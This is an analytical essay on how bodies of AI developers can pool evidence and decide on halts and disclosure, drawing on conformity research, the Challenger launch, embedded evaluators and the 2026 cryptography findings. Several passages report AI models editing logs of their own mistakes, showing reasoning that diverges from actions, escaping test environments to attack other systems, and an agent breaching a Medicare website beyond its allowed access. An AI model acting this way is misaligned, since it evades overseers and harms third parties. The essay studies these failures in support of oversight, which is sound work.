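The best-supported precaution is for members to write down their estimates before they hear anybody else's. In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, people had to say which of three lines matched another in length after several actors had given the same wrong answer. They made errors 36.8% of the time, compared with less than 1% without this pressure. Errors fell sharply when people could answer in private, and by three-quarters when one other person gave the right answer. Asch's participants did not exchange reasons, and doing so would probably have weakened the effect. But judging how dangerous a model is is much harder than comparing lines, so members have more reason to defer to a confident colleague.

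The chair should then reveal all the estimates at once, without names, so that members can't follow the first speaker. In a body of five companies, members may guess who wrote what, but even imperfect anonymity makes it harder to defer to the most senior person. Members should give a probability of danger separately from their view on halting, and the chair should keep the discussion on whether that probability exceeds the threshold. Otherwise members may end up discussing the easier question of whether the model is "probably safe".

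Discussion is worth keeping because members need each other's evidence. Outside staff can prepare a briefing with the best case for each decision, as deliberative polls do. Members can say which test or log each of their reasons comes from, so the body can see when several reasons share one source. After the discussion, members give a second private estimate, and the body compares the median with its threshold. A larger body could copy Navajas by dividing 20 experts into four groups that deliberate separately and averaging the groups' answers.

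Mixing people with different leanings should also help, because evenly split groups depolarise strongly. But Sunstein notes that nobody can say which mixture of views is appropriate without first making some judgement about the question itself. A body with equal numbers of people who favour and oppose halts may be badly skewed if nearly all the informed opinion is on one side.

A body can check whether its discussions help by keeping members' estimates from before and after they talk. The estimates could include forecasts of things that will be known within months, such as whether the next model will solve a particular cyber range. If the later forecasts are usually more accurate, the body has reason to trust its discussions. If members are only becoming more certain, the median of their first estimates is the safer guide.

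## Evidence and doubts that members do not share

Members of a group of AI developers can use each other's evidence only if somebody mentions it. In experiments, groups spend much of their time discussing facts that everyone already knew. Members may also keep a doubt to themselves out of loyalty, or because voicing it would harm their company.

### Three developers with one warning each

Suppose three developers use the same new training method and must decide together whether to halt every run that relies on it. They all know that the resulting models pass the standard safety tests, follow instructions well and have caused customers no trouble. Each developer has also seen one odd thing. At the first, a model edited the log of its own mistakes. At the second, a model's visible reasoning stopped matching its actions. At the third, a model looked for a way to copy files out of its test environment.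 Each could have an innocent explanation, such as a bug.

Suppose the probability of danger is 0.5% given the reassuring facts alone. Each warning sign is four times as likely to appear if the method is dangerous as if it is safe, independently of the other signs, so each one multiplies the odds of danger by four. The body's threshold for halting is 10%.

| Warning signs known | Probability of danger | Right decision on that evidence |
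|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | Continue |
| 1 | 2% | Continue |
| 2 | 7% | Continue |
| 3 | 24% | Halt |

Each developer knows of one warning sign, estimates the risk at 2% and favours continuing. Collecting private estimates before the discussion doesn't help, because the median is also 2%. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, in which members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

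Chance works against pooling. If each member mentions any given fact they know with probability *m*, and *k* members know it, the probability that it comes up is:

$$1-(1-m)^k$$

With *m* at 0.3, a reassuring fact that all three developers know comes up with probability 0.66, while a warning that only one knows comes up with probability 0.30. The group discovers the danger if at least two developers mention their warnings, because the third then knows all three and can say so, but the probability of this is only 0.22. A chair will therefore learn more by asking each company to list every odd result it has seen than by asking whether the method seems safe.

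### Hidden profiles in the laboratory

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best on the full set of facts. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose that candidate. When the researchers divided the facts so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, about 18% did. In one version, 61% of members favoured the same weaker candidate before the discussion, and 71% of groups chose that candidate after it.

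Many researchers have since repeated the experiment with other tasks. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones by two standard deviations, a very large difference for psychology. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups did better when they mentioned more of the unshared facts. Meeting through computers rather than in person made no difference.

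Sharing all the facts does not ensure that members weigh them fairly. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) found that people who had formed a preference from partial information often kept it even after they received all the information, because they gave more weight to facts that supported it. In the example, the second developer might hear about the edited log and dismiss it as somebody else's bug.

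These studies show how badly groups handle a hidden profile, but not how often real groups face one. The researchers designed their tasks so that the unshared facts pointed to the right answer. In a real meeting, the facts only one company knows may be trivial or point to the wrong answer.

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that Google, Meta and Anthropic, like OpenAI, disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and attacked other systems. Any one of these incidents alone could look like a company's own mistake, but together they suggest a problem with how the industry trains or contains its models. The companies did not know about the attacks as they happened, however, so they could not have pooled warnings at the time.

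### Why rivals keep quiet

Participants in most of these experiments want the same outcome and lose nothing by sharing what they know. In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera (2009) made group members compete. The competitors held back more of the facts that only they knew and were more reluctant to give up their first preference. Their decisions were worse, mainly because of that reluctance. If AI developers behave the same way, a rule that makes them share evidence will solve less than half of the problem.

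AI developers also have reasons for silence that students in laboratory experiments do not. One is protecting trade secrets, since it is hard to explain a warning sign without describing how the company trains its models. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, cites a source who said that information AI companies treat as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. Developers can also have unselfish reasons for secrecy. When Anthropic withheld details of what was speeding up its research, its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing them would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

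Liability is another reason developers may withhold evidence. An honest account of a failure can be used in court, and California's suit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Companies preparing to sell shares at very high valuations also have reputations to protect. The first company to report a problem looks worse than its rivals, even if they have the same problem and haven't looked for it. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement on sharing threat information is an attempt to make such reports less damaging to the companies that make them.

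### Groupthink

Members can also hide doubts from colleagues on their own side, as in groupthink. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), Janis described members who want unanimity so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. He thought this was most likely when the group is isolated from outside advice, has a leader who makes a preference known, lacks a methodical procedure and is under stress. The symptoms of groupthink include members censoring their own doubts, mistaking silence for agreement, pressuring dissenters and shielding the leader from unwelcome information.

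Janis drew the theory from case studies, above all President Kennedy's decision to back the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He knew how each case had ended before he looked for symptoms, and knowing the outcome makes symptoms easy to find. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs decision using records that Janis could not have seen, and argued that Kennedy's political calculations explained it better than pressure to agree did.

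Laboratory tests support parts of the theory. In an experiment by Matie Flowers (1977), teams whose leader invited all views proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leader pushed a preferred answer. Team cohesion made no difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) compared historical cases and linked the symptoms to faulty procedures, but not to cohesion or stress. A 1994 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues, however, found that cohesion harmed decisions when other conditions on Janis's list were also present. The evidence that domineering leaders and poor procedures harm decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that cohesion does. A body of rival developers is unlikely to be too cohesive, but a safety committee inside one company might be.

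### The Challenger teleconference

NASA planned to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* on the morning of 28 January 1986, in colder weather than on any earlier launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, were worried about the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between booster segments. Cold rubber springs back slowly, so hot gas might leak out before the rings closed the gap. The evening before the planned launch, 34 engineers and managers discussed this by telephone from Thiokol's plant in Utah and NASA's Marshall and Kennedy centres in Alabama and Florida.

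Thiokol engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson explained that the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), had let more hot gas past the rings than any other. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below that temperature. NASA's managers objected that gas had also got past the rings on a launch at 75°F (24°C), so the link with cold looked weak. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against it.

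Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson made their case again, then stopped when it was clear they were making no progress. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch without polling the engineers.

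When the call resumed, Thiokol manager Joseph Kilminster said that the evidence was inconclusive and that the company now supported launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. NASA wanted the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, refused to sign it, so Kilminster did. Mulloy and his superior at Marshall never told the officials who made the final launch decision that there had been a dispute. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven crew members died.

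NASA normally expected a contractor to show that a launch was safe. Boisjoly and Lund later testified that during the call, Thiokol instead had to show that it was unsafe, which nobody could do conclusively with so few cold launches to study. Nobody had proposed changing the standard, but the group had in effect raised its threshold for halting the launch from a modest probability of disaster to near-certainty.

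The participants also missed evidence that was available to all of them. They looked for a pattern among the launches that had damaged O-rings and left out the undamaged ones. The presidential commission that investigated the accident included both and found that O-rings had suffered damage on all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. Pooling private facts would not have revealed this pattern, because someone first had to ask for the data on launches without damage.

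Moorhead, Ference and Neck (1991), in *Group Decision Fiascoes Continue*, read the teleconference before the Challenger launch as groupthink. Managers put pressure on Lund, left out the dissenting engineers and took silence for consent. After years of archival research, the sociologist Diane Vaughan instead traced the decision to the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). This is her term for people coming to accept a known fault because it has not yet caused a disaster.

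Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for no damage. They studied it, concluded that the damage would stay within limits and that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and approved the next flight. They did the same after later flights, and every safe return seemed to confirm their reasoning. By January 1986, Thiokol's engineers had themselves accepted the risk in writing for years, so their sudden objection seemed poorly supported. Vaughan found that the managers had followed NASA's rules that night. They were hardly close-knit either, since they worked for different organisations in three places and argued openly.

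Vaughan's account explains more, because it shows why sensible people found the warning weak. It explains less about Thiokol's private half-hour discussion, where Lund was plainly under pressure. The two accounts suggest different remedies. Better chairing would have helped with the pressure, but only earlier action could have stopped the slow acceptance of damage. AI developers could set down in advance which behaviours a model should never show, then count every exception they allow. Otherwise, a company may explain away so many strange transcripts that its records become the best argument against a halt.

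### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Janis recommended assigning at least one member to play devil's advocate and argue against whatever the group favours. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that this led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. But an assigned critic seems to be a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of an assigned one, and found that groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. Related work by Nemeth and colleagues that year found that people who heard a devil's advocate, knowing the objection was an act, thought of more arguments for the view they already held and felt surer of themselves.

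Sincere disagreement also helps groups solve hidden profiles. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile about choosing a job candidate. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved it. Groups whose members began with different preferences did significantly better, even when every member's first choice was wrong, mostly because they discussed the case more intensively.

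A developer body can find its sincere dissenters by having members write down a probability of danger before the meeting. The chair can then ask whoever gave the highest figure to speak first and at length. If everyone gives a similar figure, the body can't produce a sincere dissenter on demand, but an assigned critic is still better than none.

Recording dissent deals with a different failure. McDonald's objections did not reach the officials who could have stopped the launch. They might have if a rule had required every written dissent to go up with the recommendation, in the dissenter's own words. Everyone would also have filled in a form, so nobody would have had to break a silence in front of their bosses when asked "does anyone disagree?" But lawyers can obtain such records, so a company worried about a lawsuit may tell its representatives to write as little as possible. The record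 would then show agreement even where people had doubts.

Protected reporting lets employees take a concern past their managers. In 2024, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had made staff waive their rights to federal whistleblower compensation and prevented them from alerting the authorities to risks. OpenAI pointed to a policy protecting such disclosures and said it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, according to ZDNET's *OpenAI shares safety updates after whistleblower complaints, lawmaker demands*.

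Allowing employees to raise concerns does not ensure that anyone acts on them. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, Frenkel and colleagues report, citing messages they saw and the workers' accounts. A reporting channel needs to end with someone who is not responsible for the release date, such as a committee of independent directors.

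Protection can also fail in practice. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while collaborating with outsiders on safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi warns that the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage other employees from talking to outsiders.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company but for another organisation, so they can look for warnings that staff have missed or don't want to raise. Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised in September 2026 to bring in such evaluators and give them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. As of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters sources in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately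 describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. Six METR staff have offices, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity group SecureBio,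 for example, needs the company's approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and gave each a narrow task. METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Apollo Research is to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce is to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

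| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six staff | Six staff, for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| What they can see | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
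| Who may publish | METR, with no company veto | Apollo, but employees' remarks need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Transluce, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
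| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's September principles for assessors also included time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, and its November protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods". A delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but it is harder to defend when the finding is that a company broke its own safety rules. Press accounts of Anthropic's terms mention redactions but no right to delay.

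Anthropic's terms are clearly closer to employee-like access than OpenAI's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The difference that most affects whether doubts stay hidden is who can talk to whom. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. But a worried engineer who would speak quietly to an outsider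 may not do so if the company will hear about it first.

Investigators also need time to use the access they are given. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

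METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, illustrates how redactions can limit what readers can check. It came from an earlier, separate arrangement that let Anthropic remove anything non-public. METR reported that it could freely state its main conclusions about risk but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers had to take the conclusions largely on trust, and McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check.

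Even so, the arrangement made a disagreement public. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is the kind of sincere dissent that Nemeth's experiments support, and it came from people whose careers don't depend on the company's next release.

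That independence has limits, because the companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for the work. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years, which gives Accenture a strong interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

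None of these arrangements would solve the case of the three developers. METR has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it the obvious candidate to connect warnings from different companies, but even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the work of its embedded team there, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Negotiators had also discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. These restrictions protect trade secrets, and without them the companies might not let anyone in. Transluce's full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop an OpenAI release, but a warning sign that looks minor to that committee may never reach the rival company that has the next warning sign.

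## Deciding what to disclose, to whom and when

After pooling their evidence, the members of a developer body may find that they hold something dangerous, such as a way to break a widely used encryption method. They must then decide whether to reveal that the finding exists, how much detail to give, who should receive it, and when.

Revealing that a weakness exists gives defenders a reason to replace the faulty system, but it also lets attackers know that a search will succeed. In July 2026 Anthropic described asking its model Claude for a better attack on a standard cipher. Claude at first considered the task impossible. After a researcher pointed out that models tend to give up on such problems, Claude redesigned its search and found an improved attack within about a week. An attacker who already knows that a weakness exists doesn't need such encouragement to keep searching.

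Disclosing the details of a flaw lets defenders check the claim and sometimes fix the flaw, but it may also show attackers how to exploit it. Whether defenders need the details depends on the remedy. Programmers need to know where a bug is to fix it, but people can stop using a weak cipher without knowing what is wrong with it.

Telling a small group about a dangerous finding first lets its members prepare before attackers learn of it, but each additional recipient may leak it. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak among 20 recipients is about 33%. Delaying wider disclosure helps only if defenders use the time, because attackers may find the weakness themselves in the meantime.

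A simple model combines these effects. Suppose users replace a weak system at a steady pace over *T* months, while attackers discover the weakness at a constant rate *h* per month and can then exploit every system still in use. The expected exposure, counted in months during which attackers could break everything, is:

$$E=\int_0^T \left(1-e^{-ht}\right)\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)dt$$

| Policy | Months to replace the system | Attackers' monthly discovery rate | Expected exposure (months) |
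|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 48 | 2% | 6.1 |
| Announce the weakness, withhold details | 12 | 5% | 1.0 |
| The same, but users don't hurry | 48 | 5% | 11.6 |
| Publish everything | 12 | They know at once | 6.0 |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Announcing the weakness without details is by far the best policy if users respond to the warning, and the worst if they ignore it. Publishing everything would be equally good only if it made users replace the system in about two months.

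### The cryptography weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to switch to different algorithms. Suitable replacements already exist in the "post-quantum" standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers and which the weaknesses don't affect.

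The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Others then learned of the findings in stages. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The head of the internet company Cloudflare said his company had been "briefed on something". On 2 December the NSA told the public that AI companies had made discoveries affecting codes in current use, and three days later the two companies confirmed that the discoveries were theirs.

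Either company could have published alone, the situation that produces the unilateralist's curse, but neither did. Their choices also fit the second row of the table. Defenders need a reason to move to the new codes more than they need a description of the flaw. The companies also acted on their warning by moving up the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

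Withholding the dates is harder to justify. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this without the dates. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces private talks between the administration and the laboratories back to the summer. A rival might infer from the dates which generation of model made the discovery, but the public could also see how long it waited for a warning.

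Defenders' reactions can also give away details. According to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used code. An attacker could take that, rightly or wrongly, as a hint about where to look.

### Mixed messages from officials

The official warnings seemed to conflict. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the NSA called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other federal offices said recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

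Elon Musk issued a warning early on 3 December and said a day later that there was "no immediate risk". Both can be true, because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they have a way to break the code. A ministry whose cables must stay secret for ten years therefore already has a problem, while someone buying shoes online does not. Few people would have worked that out from the announcements, and such confusion matters because a warning does good only if people act on it.

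The reassurances were also less independent than they looked. The three US agencies made their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Encryption Scare*. The companies also consulted the government about their own statement. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technical officer called the discovery new and valid and saw no immediate threat, but his agency had learned of it from the NSA. Unless British mathematicians checked the work themselves, all three reassurances may rest on the same evidence.

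### The reported request to pause

The NSA also reportedly tried to limit how much there would be to disclose. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. When the report appeared, neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every laboratory complied. The joint statement announced no pause and suggests that testing continues, according to an AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

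The companies' statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that people come to trust codes that survive attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers with no such financial interest would agree with her.

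VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. The weight of that concern depends on how far ahead the Americans are. If they lead by a year, a pause of a few months harms defenders little and leaves less to steal. If a foreign laboratory is only weeks behind, a pause mostly keeps defenders ignorant.

Whether to restrict research also depends on what it is for. Finding a flaw in a post-quantum standard would be very useful now, before everyone adopts the standard. Turning a known weakness in an old code into a working attack helps defenders much less, because they have already been advised to stop using that code. According to VandeHei, the laboratories have not broken current encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. It seems reasonable to let only a small, closely guarded team develop working attacks, while a pause on all cryptography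 research would also stop the search for flaws in new standards.

### Attacks that Anthropic published

Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries differently. On 28 July 2026 it published two attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Each cost about $100,000 to find. The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. It cut the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK's smallest version by a factor of 67 million, from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>. The second was on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. It was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks but still far from practical, because the defender would first have to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages chosen by the attacker.

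Anthropic released full papers on both and code demonstrating the attack on HAWK. It had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

In November, the company took a middle course with four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. It gave drafts to the US government and, on 16 November, to several outside cryptographers, then published on 30 November. The cryptographers belonged to a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations against even the standards' smallest versions.

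| | July 2026 | November 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A scheme not yet in use, and a shortened cipher | The mathematics behind two new standards | Codes in current use |
| Who heard first | HAWK's designers, the US government, industry partners | Outside cryptographers, the US government | The US government |
| What came out | Full papers | Full papers | Only that weaknesses exist |
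| What defenders gain from the details | They can drop or redesign the scheme | They can check the standards before relying on them | Little, since replacements already exist |

People's reliance on the affected codes could justify the different choice in December. An attacker could do nothing with a break of HAWK, but NIST and HAWK's designers needed the details to judge it. Outside checking also mattered, because two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, took nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. In July, Anthropic asked how researchers should respond if a model found an attack with immediate real-world effects, and said that academia, government and industry should answer together. By December, two companies and the government had answered that question for one case, largely in private.

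The July release still carried some risk. Anthropic also published the prompts and Claude's reasoning from the session that produced the key idea for the AES attack. Although the result was harmless, other people could learn from this material how to get a harmful one.

The two-week wait in November drew the opposite complaint. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer shared the review group's new website, and people took the group's existence as a sign that some vital code had been broken. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen the research in advance, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, blames the commentators and thinks everyone should have waited.

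Kobeissi's complaint seems the stronger one. The wait was useful because it gave the reviewers time to work out what resources the attack would take. But once the rumours started, Anthropic could have announced a publication date and listed the unaffected systems, which would have told attackers almost nothing.

### Sharing findings with rivals

Companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum can also tell each other about a finding, under their voluntary agreement of March 2025. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

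1. Vulnerabilities in AI models, such as "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safeguards.
2. Threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models.
3. "Capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), only member firms receive the shared information, and they may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. These restrictions should make members more willing to share, but the limit on use is hard to enforce because engineers who learn that a rival's model has a new ability can't forget it when they return to work on their own model.

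In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either harmless or harmful ends. The update gives no count and no example of a dangerous capability that one firm revealed to another, which would be the most valuable kind of warning and the one a company has most reason to withhold.

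The Forum has described the agreement in three public documents, but none of them includes its text. Outsiders therefore don't know whether members face any deadline once they decide to share, which staff may see the material, what happens to a firm that misuses it, or whether a recipient may warn a government. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

The December findings would fall under the agreement only indirectly. A model's ability to find a weakness in internet encryption is arguably a capability of concern, but the weakness itself is not a flaw in an AI model. The companies' joint statement describes reports to the government and does not mention the Forum.

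### Telling the people affected

In June 2026, OpenAI asked one of its agents to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. The agent got past restrictions on a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It viewed unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

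Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to 19 June and shows that OpenAI had logged it by 12 August. OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, by an email that officials saw the next day. It sent the email to a public mailbox for disclosures, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the choice of mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

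OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". The Forum similarly argues for giving companies time, since early reports can be unreliable. But OpenAI could have told the Australians in August that an agent had probably entered their site and that details would follow.

Privately telling a website's owner about a breach also avoids the usual risk of disclosure, which is helping attackers. The owner needs the details to close the gap and look for other intruders. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government had not noticed the breach. Without OpenAI's email, it might never have found out. When a finding concerns a particular victim, a developer body should treat telling that victim as a separate and urgent decision.

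### The bird flu votes of 2011 and 2012

The best-known votes on whether to disclose dangerous research were about bird flu. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it.

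Fouchier had already described his result at a conference, so it was too late to keep its existence secret. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, unanimously recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the main conclusions without the methods and mutations needed to repeat the work. Researchers and health officials with a good reason to see the rest would get it privately.

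The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised papers, and reversed itself. It backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared within three months.

Some of the change came from better evidence. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that ferrets which caught the virus through the air did not die of it, contrary to what many readers had assumed. The board also heard that the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild. A practical failure mattered too, because nobody had built a system for sharing the details privately, and export controls and freedom-of-information law made it difficult to do so. The compromise the board had chosen in December was therefore hardly available in March.

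One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the agenda and the speakers to produce the result. If he was right, some votes depended more on which arguments members heard than on the danger. No known outbreak has come from either paper, but that is weak evidence about whether the vote was wise.

AI developers who plan to share details only with "trusted researchers" should settle in advance who qualifies, how they will get access and whether the law allows it.

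### The physicists' secret of 1939

*Scientists with a Secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how physicists tried to keep a discovery from Nazi Germany in early 1939. Chemists in Berlin had just published evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might be possible. He asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to withhold their measurements of the released neutrons.

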